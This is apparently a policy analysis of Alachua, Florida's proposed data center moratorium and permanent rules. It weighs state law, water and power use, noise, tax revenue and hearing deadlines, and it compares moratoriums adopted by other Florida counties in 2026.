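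The two tenants together expect to use 60 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt threshold stops them if the ordinance includes the state's rule on shared sites. Data centers run fairly steadily, so the combined peak would probably stay above 50 megawatts even if the tenants didn't reach their highest use at the same time. Without the rule on shared sites, each tenant could claim to be a separate 30-megawatt customer. The order of filing could also matter, because if the first tenant applied alone, the county might approve it before the second appeared months later.

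The hospital goes ahead in Lakeland because of the exemption and in Palm Beach County because a server room uses far less than 50 megawatts. In DeSoto and North Port, whether it goes ahead depends on definitions that news coverage of the votes did not include. North Port's draft also exempts property "impacted" by hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton, which could cover much more than the storm-damaged property that SB 180 protects. When a commissioner asked whether this exemption applied to the pending data center, Fuino said he did not know.

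News reports also don't give the definitions in Alachua's ordinance. They say only that it concerns AI data centers and stops the city from accepting applications. If the ordinance doesn't define "AI data center", the 40-megawatt developer and the landlord could both claim to be building cloud storage, and the city would have to prove otherwise before any computers were installed. If it uses the state definition without an exemption, it would stop both of them but might also apply to the hospital. Alachua could avoid both problems by using the state definition, leaving out "AI" and adding Lakeland's exemption for server rooms, provided the title in its public notice is broad enough to cover the change.

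## Using the twelve months to write permanent rules

The Alachua commission's agenda for October 26, 2026 listed the second reading of the moratorium, Ordinance 26-17, and the first reading of Ordinance 27-01, an update of the comprehensive plan that could determine what data center developers may build after the moratorium ends. MyTown's *Alachua, FL*, a page that copies local agendas, includes both items and describes the moratorium as covering "data centers and large load facilities," a broader category than the "AI data centers" in news reports. The agenda shows only planned votes, so neither vote is confirmed.

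### What the draft plan would allow

The city's September draft allowed data centers on Industrial land, capped their floor area at a quarter of the property, and required them to use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. The city would later write rules on electricity, noise, heat, wastewater, and buffers between data centers and their neighbors.

On the 104-acre battery site, the limit on floor area works out as follows:

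104 acres × 43,560 square feet per acre = 4,530,240 square feet of land

4,530,240 × 0.25 = 1,132,560 square feet of building

That is four times the floor area of the 12 buildings there now. If part of the site is county land, the city's limit would apply only to the rest, so the total would be smaller.

The draft had no limit on electricity. Project Swan in Lakeland would draw about 200 watts per square foot, by its developer's figures. Direct Message News' *Lakeland, Florida just paused a 600,000-square-foot, 100-megawatt data center* (2026) gives a larger building, which lowers the figure to 167 watts. Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County commissioners move forward with 2nd hearing* reports that a prospective operator told commissioners his data center of nearly 20 megawatts would cover 200,000 square feet, which works out to about 100 watts per square foot.

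Within this range, the largest building allowed on the battery site would draw between 113 and 227 megawatts, but the listing advertises no more than 57. At Project Swan's density, 57 megawatts would fit into 285,000 square feet, almost exactly the existing floor area, so the proposed ratio would not limit power use there. To keep such a dense building under 50 megawatts, the city would need a ratio of about 0.055, which would also rule out many ordinary factories, so a limit in megawatts would be simpler.

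### Ban, silence or conditions

The Sierra Club also objected that the draft set no maximum for water use and didn't require developers to prove that nearby wells, springs and the aquifer would be safe. A comprehensive plan usually leaves such details to the land development regulations, so their absence doesn't prove that the final rules would be weak.

The group's replacement policy would keep large-scale data centers and "other high-intensity data-center uses" out of every future land use category. The second phrase needs a definition, because applicants and planners couldn't tell from it whether a 10-megawatt building was high-intensity. The phrase would also extend the ban to projects that SB 484 may not protect from SB 180. Other counties have accepted that risk. Walton County's text bans data centers outright, and in August Escambia County approved a ban and began work on a moratorium,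 according to *Escambia Commission Approves Ordinance Banning Data Centers, Starts Process For Moratorium* (2026). If a court strikes down one, a county with both would still have the other, although SB 180 threatens both.

News reports did not cover what the Planning & Zoning Board recommended on September 8, when the Sierra Club wanted the board to oppose the Industrial language. The minutes would show the recommendation, and the text of Ordinance 27-01 would show whether the language was still included at the commission's first reading seven weeks later.

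Removing the language is a smaller step than banning data centers and probably safer before October 2027. It would leave the plan as it was, so SB 180 would have no new restriction to void. Alachua County relies on the absence of such language for its position, publicized at its June 9 commission meeting, that large-scale data centers are not an allowed use on its land. The city would need to publish a similar interpretation of its own code, which would have the same weakness for small projects.

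Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, has considered firm conditions. During a pause that began in December 2025, its planning commission proposed requiring closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water. It also proposed requiring on-site clean energy for any data center over 5 megawatts, according to Grady Newsource's *Concerned resident speaks at Athens-Clarke County Planning Commission*. After 10 hours of meetings, the mayor and commissioners had to choose between accepting the rules and extending the pause.

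Alachua will need evidence to defend whichever approach it takes. The City of Savannah proposed a 155-day pause, with an option to extend, during which staff would study infrastructure capacity, zoning, site standards and changes to the comprehensive plan. Clay County's ordinance, which Putnam County reproduces, requires staff to recommend zoning, permitting, infrastructure and environmental rules after their review. Alachua's staff could study the same topics, but their findings would depend on the city's own wells, power lines and neighborhoods.

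### Water

Mainstreet Daily News reported that Dan Rittenhouse estimated a 200,000-square-foot building would use 1 million to 1.5 million gallons of water a day, and thought the full battery site could use six times as much. At 100 gallons a person, Alachua's residents use about 1.1 million gallons a day at home, so by his estimate one building could use as much as all of them.

His estimate can be checked against the electricity available. Nearly all the power a data center uses becomes heat, and evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat. One megawatt over a full day is 24,000 kilowatt-hours.

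24,000 ÷ 2.55 ≈ 9,400 gallons evaporated per megawatt per day

Cooling towers also drain some water to flush out minerals. In a typical tower, this raises total water use by about a third, to 12,500 gallons a day per megawatt. A data center would therefore need 80 to 120 megawatts to use 1 million to 1.5 million gallons a day, even if it removed all its heat by evaporation. The battery site is advertised with 27 megawatts now and 57 at most.

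Most data centers use much less water than that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that U.S. data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and directly consumed 66 billion liters of water. That averages about 2,400 gallons per megawatt per day.

| Cooling | Gallons a day at 27 megawatts | Gallons a day at 57 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | 340,000 | 710,000 |
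| U.S. average, 2023 | 64,000 | 136,000 |
| Sealed loop with air-cooled equipment | Almost none for cooling | Almost none for cooling |

The would-be operator in Pasco County said he would use no water for cooling and about 200,000 gallons for restrooms, though Tampa Bay 28 did not give the period. His building would have the same floor area as the one in Rittenhouse's estimate. He has an interest in making his project sound harmless, but air-cooled data centers exist, and the contrast shows that floor area is a poor guide to water use.

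Rittenhouse's figures are realistic for a much larger campus. Google reported that its data centers in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed nearly 1 billion gallons of water in 2023, or about 2.7 million a day. Data centers often recycle their water, but cooling towers still lose some to evaporation each time it circulates. One reader of the Mainstreet Daily News article cited recycling in calling Rittenhouse's estimate nonsense.

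The city must then compare these amounts with its wells' spare capacity, meaning what they can pump beyond present demand, and with the limit in its water permit. Staff should put both numbers in the background study for the new plan. The last version, the City of Alachua's *Data and Analysis for Evaluation & Appraisal Update to the Comprehensive Plan* (2020), is six years old. Every 100,000 gallons a day of spare capacity would support about 8 megawatts with full evaporative cooling, or about 42 megawatts at the national average for water use. Peak demand matters more than average demand, because a data center needs the most cooling on the same hot, dry days when residents water their lawns.

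Reclaimed water would reduce demand on the wells, but the supply is limited. If every resident sent 70 gallons a day to the sewer, the city would have roughly 800,000 gallons a day to treat. A 57-megawatt center with full evaporative cooling could take nearly all of it. Any reclaimed water that the city now returns to the ground would evaporate instead, so the benefit to the aquifer would be smaller than the reduction in pumping.

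That aquifer also feeds the region's rivers and springs. On June 9 the county commission adopted a resolution on ways to reduce groundwater pumping so that the Lower Santa Fe and Ichetucknee rivers could meet their minimum flows, Alachua County reported. The resolution doesn't bind the city, but staff would struggle to justify a large new groundwater use without explaining how it fits with that effort.

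SB 484, *An act relating to data centers* (Florida Legislature, 2026), settles some of the water rules for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. A regional water management district may not give one a permit if its water use would harm the area's water resources. An applicant seeking at least 100,000 gallons a day must list all its water sources and losses and submit a conservation plan. The district cannot approve a permit without a hearing. It must require reclaimed water in place of some or all of the groundwater when a suitable supply reaches the property line and is feasible to use.

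The law also gives the city's own rules more force. A district may not issue a permit for a use that is "prohibited by the applicable local government zoning regulations and comprehensive plan." Because the text has "and" rather than "or," the city should put any prohibition in both documents. Without one, the district must issue the permit if the applicant shows that the use is reasonable and beneficial, is in the public interest and will not interfere with existing users.

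The state's special rules apply to data centers that seek their own permits. A data center that bought water from the city would ordinarily rely on the city's permit, so the conservation plan and special hearing might never apply to it. Alachua can close that gap by making large water users sign a service agreement that caps their daily use. It should require the same of smaller data centers, since a 27-megawatt center is outside the state's special rules however it gets its water.

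### Electricity and bills

Florida law partly addresses the Sierra Club's complaint that the draft didn't make the company pay for infrastructure. It requires the rates for large load customers to cover the full cost of serving them, including new connections, transmission lines and power plants. Other customers may not bear the risk that a large customer fails to pay. Regulators can approve financial guarantees, minimum contract periods, exit fees and "take-or-pay" terms, which make customers pay for the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. Utilities had to file such rates with the Florida Public Service Commission by October 1, 2026.

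But the law applies to a "public utility," a term that excludes city utilities and rural cooperatives in this part of the Florida Statutes. Alachua runs its own electric utility, so the law does not protect that utility's customers. The law does cover Duke Energy, and the October 26 agenda included the second reading of a Duke franchise, an agreement that lets a utility use city streets and other public land for its lines. Staff should therefore first find out which utility's territory includes the battery site.

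A 57-megawatt customer of Duke's would pay state-approved rates. If the customer were the city utility's, the commission would have to write its own protections. If the city utility spent $10 million on a substation for a data center that never opened, spreading the cost over Alachua's roughly 4,500 homes would come to about $2,200 each. The city could prevent this by requiring a deposit or guarantee before construction from any customer above 5 or 10 megawatts.

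The evidence on whether data centers raise household bills is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, the power market that serves Virginia and a dozen other states, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs, which are payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks, to data centers. Yet a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. Higher demand lets a utility spread its fixed costs over more sales if it has spare capacity, but may raise prices if the utility has to build more. Florida has no market like PJM's, so the effect on local bills depends on how much new equipment a project would need and who pays for it.

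The state also bars a customer from dividing the load at one location into smaller connections to avoid the 50-megawatt category. That rule doesn't cover a project designed for 45 megawatts from the start, which could be just as hard for the city's own utility to serve.

### Noise and backup generators

SB 484 has no rules on noise, so the city has to write them. Most data center noise comes from cooling fans and compressors, which run day and night. Air-cooled designs save water but need more of this equipment, so a strict water rule could make a data center louder unless the city also limits noise.

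Portwine's petition put the site 0.3 miles, or 1,584 feet, from Turkey Creek. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the equipment measured 70 decibels at 100 feet, it would measure about 46 decibels at 1,584 feet, before counting walls, trees or wind. That is quieter than conversation, but a resident could hear it on a quiet night. A real project could be louder or quieter.

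Ordinary noise limits use a scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, which travels far and passes through walls, so a hum could comply with the limit and still keep someone awake. Staff could measure night noise at the edge of Turkey Creek now, while the site is mostly empty, and then set a limit for low frequencies as well as overall loudness. In a 2024 report, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission recommended that the state clarify that local governments may require sound studies before approving a data center.

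Backup generators are loud too, but they usually run only for tests and power failures. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and the Virginia commission found that the generators there produced less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxide pollution. The city could limit testing to weekday afternoons, but it should not assume that emergencies will be rare. Under SB 484, utilities must remain free to cut power to large customers to keep the grid stable, and a data center would probably start its generators then.

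Fuel spills may be a larger concern than exhaust on this site. A 27-megawatt data center would need about nine 3-megawatt diesel generators, each burning some 210 gallons an hour at full load. A one-day supply would be about 45,000 gallons. Alachua sits on porous limestone, so a spill can reach the aquifer quickly, and the former battery plant has a history of contamination. Double-walled tanks and a setback from wells and sinkholes would be reasonable requirements for any business that stores a lot of diesel.

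### Tax revenue and jobs

Florida exempts some data centers from sales tax on their equipment, electricity and construction materials. According to a paper posted by Putnam County, the state changed the exemption in 2025 to require an investment of at least $150 million and 100 megawatts of power for the computers. At 57 megawatts, the battery site could not qualify. The exemption may attract developers to larger sites, but it gives them little reason to choose this one.

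Most of the city's revenue would come from property tax, which Florida also charges on business equipment. At a tax rate of $5 per $1,000 of value, a project worth $150 million would bring in $750,000 a year. But much of that value would be in computers, which depreciate quickly. Staff should ask an applicant for a 10-year estimate that includes depreciation and replacement, since revenue could be highest in the first year. They would also need to account for the result of the November property tax measure, whose local effects county commissioners discussed in June.

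According to the same Virginia report, a typical 250,000-square-foot data center there had about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, while construction employed as many as 1,500 people at its peak. At that rate, the existing floor area at the battery site would support fewer than 60 permanent jobs, and the maximum under the draft plan would support about 225. The owner spent years trying to attract manufacturers, and a factory of the same size would normally employ more people. A data center could generate more tax revenue, however. In the five localities with established data center industries covered in the Virginia report, data centers supplied 1 to 31 percent of local revenue.

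The city's planners may not know of a project while they write the rules. A company can ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. SB 484 ended the agency's power to extend that period by up to another 12 months for data centers, but the first period is still as long as Alachua's moratorium. City officials should find out early whether anyone working on the rules has signed a confidentiality agreement.

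### The calendar

Alachua cannot simply postpone its plan update until SB 180's restrictions end. Florida requires every local government to review its comprehensive plan every seven years. A government that tells the state its plan needs changes then has one year to submit them for review, as Alachua County (2026) explained in a presentation to its commissioners. The city needs to check its own deadline.

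After the first of the two commission hearings on a plan update, the city has 10 working days to send the proposal to the state. The Department of Commerce has 60 days to return its objections and comments, and the city then has 180 days to hold the second hearing. The table below applies these limits, assuming the commission approved both ordinances on October 26, 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
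| October 26, 2026 | First hearing on the plan update; final vote on the moratorium |
| About November 9, 2026 | Last day to send the update to the state |
| About January 8, 2027 | State comments due |
| April 13, 2027 | City election |
| July 1, 2027 | OPPAGA study due |
| About July 7, 2027 | Last day to adopt the update, without an extension |
| October 1, 2027 | SB 180's restrictions end |
| October 26 or November 5, 2027 | Moratorium ends, depending on its effective date |

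The county's last full update took 140 days from first hearing to adoption, which gives an idea of the pace when little goes wrong. Commissioners held the first hearing on June 25, 2019, according to Alachua County's *Evaluation and Appraisal Based Amendments and Supporting Data and Analysis* (2019). The state replied without objections on August 21, and the county adopted the update on November 12, according to its ordinance. Alachua County (2019) also lists the agencies that had no comment.

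OPPAGA, the legislature's policy research office, must commission a study of large-scale data centers covering tax revenue, water, energy costs, and public health and safety. FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework* also lists economic and environmental effects among the study's topics. The recommendations on where to put data centers and how to reduce their harm should be the most useful part for Alachua. But if the city commission keeps meeting on the second and fourth Mondays, its last regular meeting before the July 7 deadline is June 28, three days before the study is due.

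The city could ask to extend the deadline, or it could adopt the rest of the update and leave data centers for later. An Alachua County staff report (2026) lists every issue staff considered for the county's plan and marks which ones are in the current batch of amendments. The city could make a similar list, put data centers in a second batch, and explain why.

City staff should start work before the study is finished, because it covers only data centers of 50 megawatts or more and won't measure Alachua's wells or the night noise at Turkey Creek. A state law based on the study is also unlikely until 2028, since the legislature's regular 2027 session will end before July. Staff could finish the local measurements by early 2027, draft rules on water service and electricity deposits in the spring, and check them against the study over the summer.

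Stricter zoning rules are harder to schedule. For projects of 50 megawatts or more, the city could rely on SB 484 and adopt them before October 2027, accepting the risk that a court disagrees. For smaller projects, the safer course is to wait until October 1. The regular meetings that month would fall on October 11 and 25, exactly two weeks apart, as the charter requires. If the moratorium ended on October 26, the city would have one day to spare, provided the new rules took effect immediately.

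October 11 is also Columbus Day, so the commission might not meet. Special meetings on October 4 and 18 would leave a week to spare, but the city would have to advertise the first hearing by September 27, while SB 180 still barred it from proposing stricter rules. Hearings on October 8 and 22 would avoid that problem, provided the planning board also held a special meeting in the first week of October.

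### If the rules are late

If the moratorium ended before the permanent rules took effect and the plan still did not mention data centers, Alachua could argue, as the county does, that they are not an allowed use. If the city had adopted the September draft but not the detailed rules, it could be worse off than if it had changed nothing, because an applicant could cite the plan's permission for data centers on Industrial land and the city would have few standards on noise, power or water to apply.

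As a safeguard, the city could write its plan so that data centers become an allowed use only when its regulations for them take effect. A developer might call that a moratorium without an end date, so the city would need a deadline for the regulations. State law already sets one by requiring a city to bring its regulations into line with a revised plan within a year of submitting the plan for review. If Alachua submitted its update on November 9, 2026, the regulations would be due by November 9, 2027, which is still later than either possible end date for the moratorium.

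The other choice is to extend the moratorium. If the commission first proposed the extension after October 1, 2027, SB 180's temporary restrictions would not apply, although the separate rule for recent hurricanes still could. The extension would need two readings before the first moratorium expired, so it would take up time at the same October meetings as the zoning rules. A second year is harder to defend in court, so the city would want a record of finished studies and drafts showing what work remained.

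A 120-day extension modeled on Hernando County's would run to February 23, 2028, which might be just long enough for a stricter comprehensive plan as well as zoning. If the commission held its first hearing on the plan on October 4, 2027, and matched the county's 2019 pace, it would adopt the amendment on February 21, two days before the extension ended. The state would still have to review the adopted version before it took effect, and any objection along the way would take longer than those two days.

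## The opposition to data centers across Florida

Alachua was fairly late to consider a moratorium. Citrus County, on the Gulf coast north of Tampa, adopted a 12-month moratorium on May 26, 2026, more than four months before Alachua's first reading. WWALS, a watershed group, called it the first Florida moratorium it had heard of in *Citrus County Datacenter Moratorium, but application already in progress 2026-05-26* (2026). By early December, at least 15 Florida counties and cities had adopted one. Orange County, which includes Orlando, was the most recent. *Orange County approves 12-month moratorium on data centers* (Schueler, 2026) reported on December 2 that county staff would use the time to study the effects of data centers and develop long-term rules.

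### How the pauses spread

The table gives the latest confirmed vote in each place. A dash means the count is unconfirmed. The table leaves out permanent bans and some smaller governments.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Length | Vote | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Citrus County | 12 months | 5-0 | Adopted |
| June | Nassau County | Up to 12 months | — | Adopted |
| June 22 | Santa Rosa County | 12 months | 3-1 | Proposed; final vote unconfirmed |
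| June 23 | Clay County | 12 months | — | Adopted |
| June 23 | Hernando County | 12 months | 4-0 | Adopted |
| June 23 | Lake County | 12 months | — | Advanced June 23; later adopted and extended |
| July | Pasco County | 12 months | Unanimous | Adopted |
| July | Sarasota County | 12 months | Unanimous | Adopted |
| July 28 | DeSoto County | 12 months | 4-0, one recusal | Adopted |
| August 3 | Flagler County | 12 months | — | Adopted |
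| August 3 | Lakeland | 12 months | 4-3 | Adopted |
| August 31 | Marion County | Up to 12 months | Unanimous (planning commission) | Proposed; county vote unconfirmed |
| August 31 | North Port | 18 months | 4-1 | First reading; final vote unconfirmed |
| September 24 | Palm Beach County | 12 months | Unanimous | Adopted |
| October 5 | Alachua | 12 months | Near-unanimous | First reading; final vote unconfirmed |
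| October 13 | Leon County | 18 months | Unanimous | Adopted |
| October 27 | Martin County | 12 months | 4-0 | Adopted |
| November 3 | St. Johns County | 12 months | Unanimous | Adopted |
| By December 2 | Orange County | 12 months | — | Adopted |

Published lists of data center moratoriums often misstate how far a measure has progressed. On June 16, Jacksonville Today included Pasco among the counties that had passed a measure, but WUSF's *A one-year moratorium may be coming for data centers in Pasco County* (2026) had reported only a first reading by planners. *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers* (Cotey, 2026) puts the final vote in July. A Palm Beach County staff report for an August hearing listed Leon County's moratorium as adopted, two months before the vote that Harter reported. The staff report may have counted an earlier instruction to staff as adoption.

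The status of the moratoriums in Hernando and Lake counties is less clear. Safuto's *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium* describes Hernando's June 23 vote as an approval, and the county's ordinance has a number. But a paper that Putnam County posted in July lists both counties as awaiting final adoption. Lake must have adopted its pause at some point, because WFTV later reported that the county had extended it through June 2027. A 12-month pause adopted that summer would have lasted until then anyway, so the first version may have been shorter. Officials who want to cite another county as a precedent can confirm adoption by asking its clerk for the signed ordinance.

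Some counties passed bans rather than temporary pauses. WUSF's *Data centers in Jackson County are officially banned* (2026) reported that the county commission voted unanimously for a ban starting on June 23, although some residents thought it had moved too quickly. 93.1 Coast Country's *Volusia County Council Prohibits Large-Scale Data Centers in Unincorporated Lands* (2026) reported that the council voted 6-0 on October 20 to prohibit data centers of 50 megawatts or more on unincorporated land.

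The start date of a pause affects what a county can do with it. Citrus County's 12-month pause ends in late May 2027, about five weeks before the state's OPPAGA study is due and four months before SB 180's restrictions expire. Orange County's pause should last until about December 2027, giving the county about two months to adopt stricter rules after the restrictions expire. Leon County's 18-month pause should last until about April 2028.

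On August 5, commissioners in Hillsborough County (2026), which includes Tampa, told staff to draft a moratorium that would take effect only after October 1, 2027, or when SB 180 expires. Waiting avoids the main legal risk but leaves the county without a moratorium for almost 14 months.

### From a rumor to a vote

Usually a site or company was named, residents crowded a public meeting, and the local government then moved to pause development. In Nassau County, the opposition followed an energy company's announcement about 1,600 acres. Residents packed the commission meeting on May 11, although the chair, Alyson McCullough, told them the county had received no applications, News4JAX reported. Commissioners quickly and unanimously approved the first reading of a temporary moratorium, according to Jacksonville Business Journal's *Nassau County moves closer to pausing data center developments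 with temporary moratorium*.

Martin County, on the southeast coast, had a specific proposal for a data center along western Kanner Highway. Residents spoke against it before commissioners voted for a moratorium, according to NewsRadio WIOD's *Another Florida County Votes To Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The 4-0 vote, which Sutton's *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development* (2026) calls unanimous, gave the county a year to consider how to handle future projects.

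Other counties acted when they had received almost no data center proposals. Sarasota County's staff had logged one inquiry and no applications when commissioners agreed to a freeze, according to Sarasota News Leader's *12-month freeze on any acceptance or approval of data center applications* (2026). Such counties were partly responding to their neighbors. Ann Taylor, the St. Johns commissioner who pressed for a pause, warned that if nearby counties closed themselves to data centers, hers would become "the path of least resistance." In Hernando, speakers pointed to Citrus and Jackson, and a planner said Pasco had asked Hernando for help with its own draft, Safuto reported.

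Taylor's argument gets more persuasive with each county that adopts a pause, so more counties could follow even if few developers were looking for land. But developers also need power lines, water and a large site, and a county without them doesn't become attractive just because a neighboring county has adopted a pause. Her colleague Christian Whitehurst doubted that St. Johns was a target.

The legislature also shifted the dispute over data centers toward county commissions. Earlier versions of SB 484 would have kept data centers a set distance from homes and schools, but the final bill left their location to local governments, according to the Miami Herald's *How Florida aims to protect consumers from data centers. See the details*. "Now our local people are in control," said Senator Gayle Harrell, a Republican with a proposed data center in her district.

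### Citrus County and the 800 acres

The Deltona Corporation, a Florida real estate and home developer, had 557 acres of industrial land at Holder Industrial Park and wanted to add about 800 more. It needed Citrus County to change the land from residential to heavy industrial in the comprehensive plan and then rezone it to match. The company forecast about 2,500 construction jobs, 825 permanent jobs and $105 million in property taxes, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County residents, commissioners in battle over potential data center in Holder*. The Engstrom family's 20 acres sat among the parcels that Deltona wanted rezoned, according to the same report. The proposed gap between their land and industry was 100 feet.

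In March the planning commission postponed the case because it found the application incomplete. Residents filled the county commission's meeting on May 12, still unsure what Deltona would build. "We know nothing," said Tracy Landry, who lives near the site, according to Tampa Bay 28. Commissioners told staff to draft a moratorium and adopted it two weeks later. *VICTORY* (2026), a post on an opponents' website, reports that the vote was 5-0. Commissioner Rebecca Bays said an AI data center would need more energy than was available, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze*.

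The pause exempted Deltona's pending rezoning but covered building permits and development orders for data centers. Even if Deltona had won its rezoning in July, it probably would have had to wait until May 2027 for permission to build a data center.

By then, revised maps showed a data center area of 675 to 777 acres, 352today reported. Joe Hicks, a resident with expertise in data center infrastructure, told the planning commission that 777 acres could support 1,800 to 2,700 megawatts, or 36 to 54 times the state's threshold for a large-scale data center. Hicks opposed the project. His figure is an estimate of what the land could hold, and Deltona had no tenant whose plans could be compared with it.

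The planning commission's mid-June hearing lasted nearly nine hours and drew more than 200 residents, most of them opposed. Deltona's representatives said the site might attract a hyperscale data center and mentioned nondisclosure agreements. The planning commission voted unanimously to recommend denial, and the county commission refused to postpone its own hearing from July 14 to November. On June 23 Deltona withdrew both applications, which ended the debate "for now" (Espy, 2026, *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*).

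Since the moratorium exempted the applications, it can't have forced Deltona to withdraw them. The unanimous recommendation and the refused delay are more likely reasons. But the moratorium gave Deltona a reason not to withdraw, because a new data center rezoning would have to wait until it ended. The moratorium also covers the 557 acres that were already industrial, where Deltona had said it had not ruled out a data center and where a developer might need only permits. The old battery site in Alachua, with its industrial buildings and substation, is more like those 557 acres than the 800 acres that drew the crowds.

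### What residents and the Sierra Club want

The residents' best argument is that a bad decision would be hard to reverse. A county can approve a data center next year if the studies are reassuring, but it can't easily remove one that drains the local wells. Destiny Decker, a 22-year-old student, made this point at Marion County's hearing in August. She said that if the water runs out, "my generation can't simply vote to get [the county's resources] back" (352Today, 2026).

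The drought also made fairness an issue. At a June hearing in Pasco County, a speaker said the county was asking her not to water her lawn or wash her car while it considered a data center that would use a huge amount of water, Tampa Bay 28 reported. Residents usually couldn't check how much water a data center would use because they didn't know which cooling system the company planned to install.

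Secrecy added to the opposition. In Palm Beach County, commissioners learned that the applicant behind Project Tango, a proposed data center west of the suburbs, was anonymous. Commissioner Sachs wanted owners to identify themselves, according to WLRN's *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt* (2026), though staff warned of legal obstacles. Residents can hardly weigh a project's promised benefits against its drawbacks without knowing who is promising them. The Florida House had removed from SB 484 a ban on local governments signing nondisclosure agreements, and the bill's Senate sponsor said he would return to the issue.

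The Sierra Club took a milder position in Hernando County than many residents did. DeeVon Quirolo, who spoke for the group, called the moratorium a smart first step. She wanted the county to keep out the largest data centers but allow small ones with closed-loop cooling and solar power. Another speaker, Patricia Zirhut, welcomed the pause but wanted a full ban. County Attorney Jon Jouben said a ban would be a taking under the Bert Harris Act, while a pause of a year or less would not.

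### The case for building

Supporters of data centers argue that a pause causes economic losses, even if the county never sees them. Jenn Pellegrino, president of the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America Action, said a Citrus moratorium would turn away billions of dollars in investment, hundreds of well-paid jobs and tax revenue that could ease the burden on working families. *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons* (Costeines, 2026) quotes her comparing the moratorium to "outright bans" favored by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Her argument fits Jackson County better, since Citrus had adopted a 12-month pause. Still, a company choosing a site this year may not wait for the pause to end.

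The economic argument for data centers is most convincing in a poor rural county. *DeSoto County fast-tracked data center project, now commissioners may hit pause* (Herman, 2026) reports that county leaders hoped the project would become an "economic lifeline." A place with a small tax base and few other investors gives up more by refusing a data center than Orange County does. Supporters can also argue that a county can still review and reject a bad application, and that state law already protects many customers from paying for a data center's power.

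The job forecasts are less plausible than the tax claim. At the staffing level Virginia's legislative auditors found, the 825 jobs forecast for Deltona would require about 4.1 million square feet of data centers, and the company had no tenant. Data centers contain a lot of taxable equipment, which supports the tax claim, but the $105 million figure is hard to assess without knowing how many years it covers.

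Jack Pritchard, one of the few people to oppose the pause at Marion County's hearing, argued that closed-loop cooling, already in wide use, addressed the environmental objections. He said a delay would waste time while the technology moved on. But the county's growth services director said rewriting the rules would take at least six months, not counting any additional study. That supports a pause of about a year if the county wants new rules before it accepts an application.

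### Why some commissioners voted no

Very few of the recorded no votes came from commissioners who wanted data centers. In Santa Rosa County, in the Panhandle, Ray Eddington cast the only no vote because he preferred a permanent ban. Kerry Smith, who had proposed the pause, replied that a total ban would be "easily defeated" on legal grounds, according to WUWF's *Santa Rosa to develop a 12-month moratorium on data centers*. North Port's one dissenter wanted to stop a pending project completely, and Lakeland's three wanted a narrower pause. In Tallahassee, in Leon County, the majority relied on existing rules instead of a pause.

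Whitehurst came closer to opposing the idea itself. He declined to support Taylor's proposal in May and questioned the facts behind the opposition in June. He said he could accept a moratorium if it made some people feel good, as long as the county's eventual policy was "based in fact, not in fear." St. Johns later adopted its pause unanimously, despite his earlier reservations.

One Alachua commissioner likely voted against the moratorium, for unknown reasons. Given this record, that vote does not necessarily mean the commissioner supports data centers.

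### DeSantis, Trump and the parties

The Miami Herald reported that Governor Ron DeSantis asked lawmakers to regulate data centers and became one of the industry's leading Republican skeptics, which sometimes put him at odds with President Donald Trump. He worried about the strain on public resources and about AI's effect on young people. After signing SB 484, he said communities could still reject data centers. But he also signed SB 180, which gives developers their best legal argument against a moratorium, so his support helps city commissioners more with voters than in court.

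The Trump administration wants data centers built quickly. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for the largest projects. His Ratepayer Protection Plan is meant to address the complaint that data centers raise household electric bills. Pellegrino cited the project in Fort Meade, in Polk County, as responsible development under the plan, though DeSantis's secretary of commerce had criticized the planning behind it. Neither the order nor the plan overrides local zoning, so they do not invalidate Alachua's pause.

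Opposition also crossed party lines in the counties. Commissioners in solidly Republican Citrus County voted unanimously for what Pellegrino described as a left-wing policy. David Jolly, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised a statewide moratorium on construction if elected and said a complete ban should be "on the table" (Perry, 2026, *David Jolly*).

Both sides brought up China. Pritchard said Marion should worry more about China than about freezing applications, while some opponents in Hernando worried about Chinese-made chips. Whitehurst repeated a claim by Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a Utah data center, that Chinese officials were behind the opposition. Jacksonville Today noted that NPR and others had questioned how much evidence there was for widespread foreign influence. Foreign influence would be a poor explanation for the opposition in Citrus, where people living beside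 the site had obvious reasons of their own.

### Ballot measures in other states

Voters in 10 states decided local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, the day St. Johns adopted its pause. CNBC counted 41 measures, and nearly all went against data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

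Florida residents generally can't force such a vote, because state law bars local referendums on development approvals and land development regulations. They have to persuade or replace their commissioners. At the May 12 meeting in Citrus, some residents warned commissioners that they could lose their seats if they approved the project.

By July 29, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, had identified 54 local data center moratoriums nationwide, and at least 15 states had considered statewide ones, S&P Global reported.

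### Public opinion and projects stopped

The number of moratoriums is only indirect evidence of public opinion. People who attend a hearing choose to be there, and counties copy one another, so 15 pauses are not 15 separate judgments about what residents want. A pause is also easy to vote for because it delays a decision that might anger someone. Polls are better evidence. Jacksonville Today reported a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their area. WOKV's *Clay County approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) cited a Gallup finding that Americans were much more willing to live near a nuclear power plant. Both results are national, and neither measures support for a particular moratorium in Florida.

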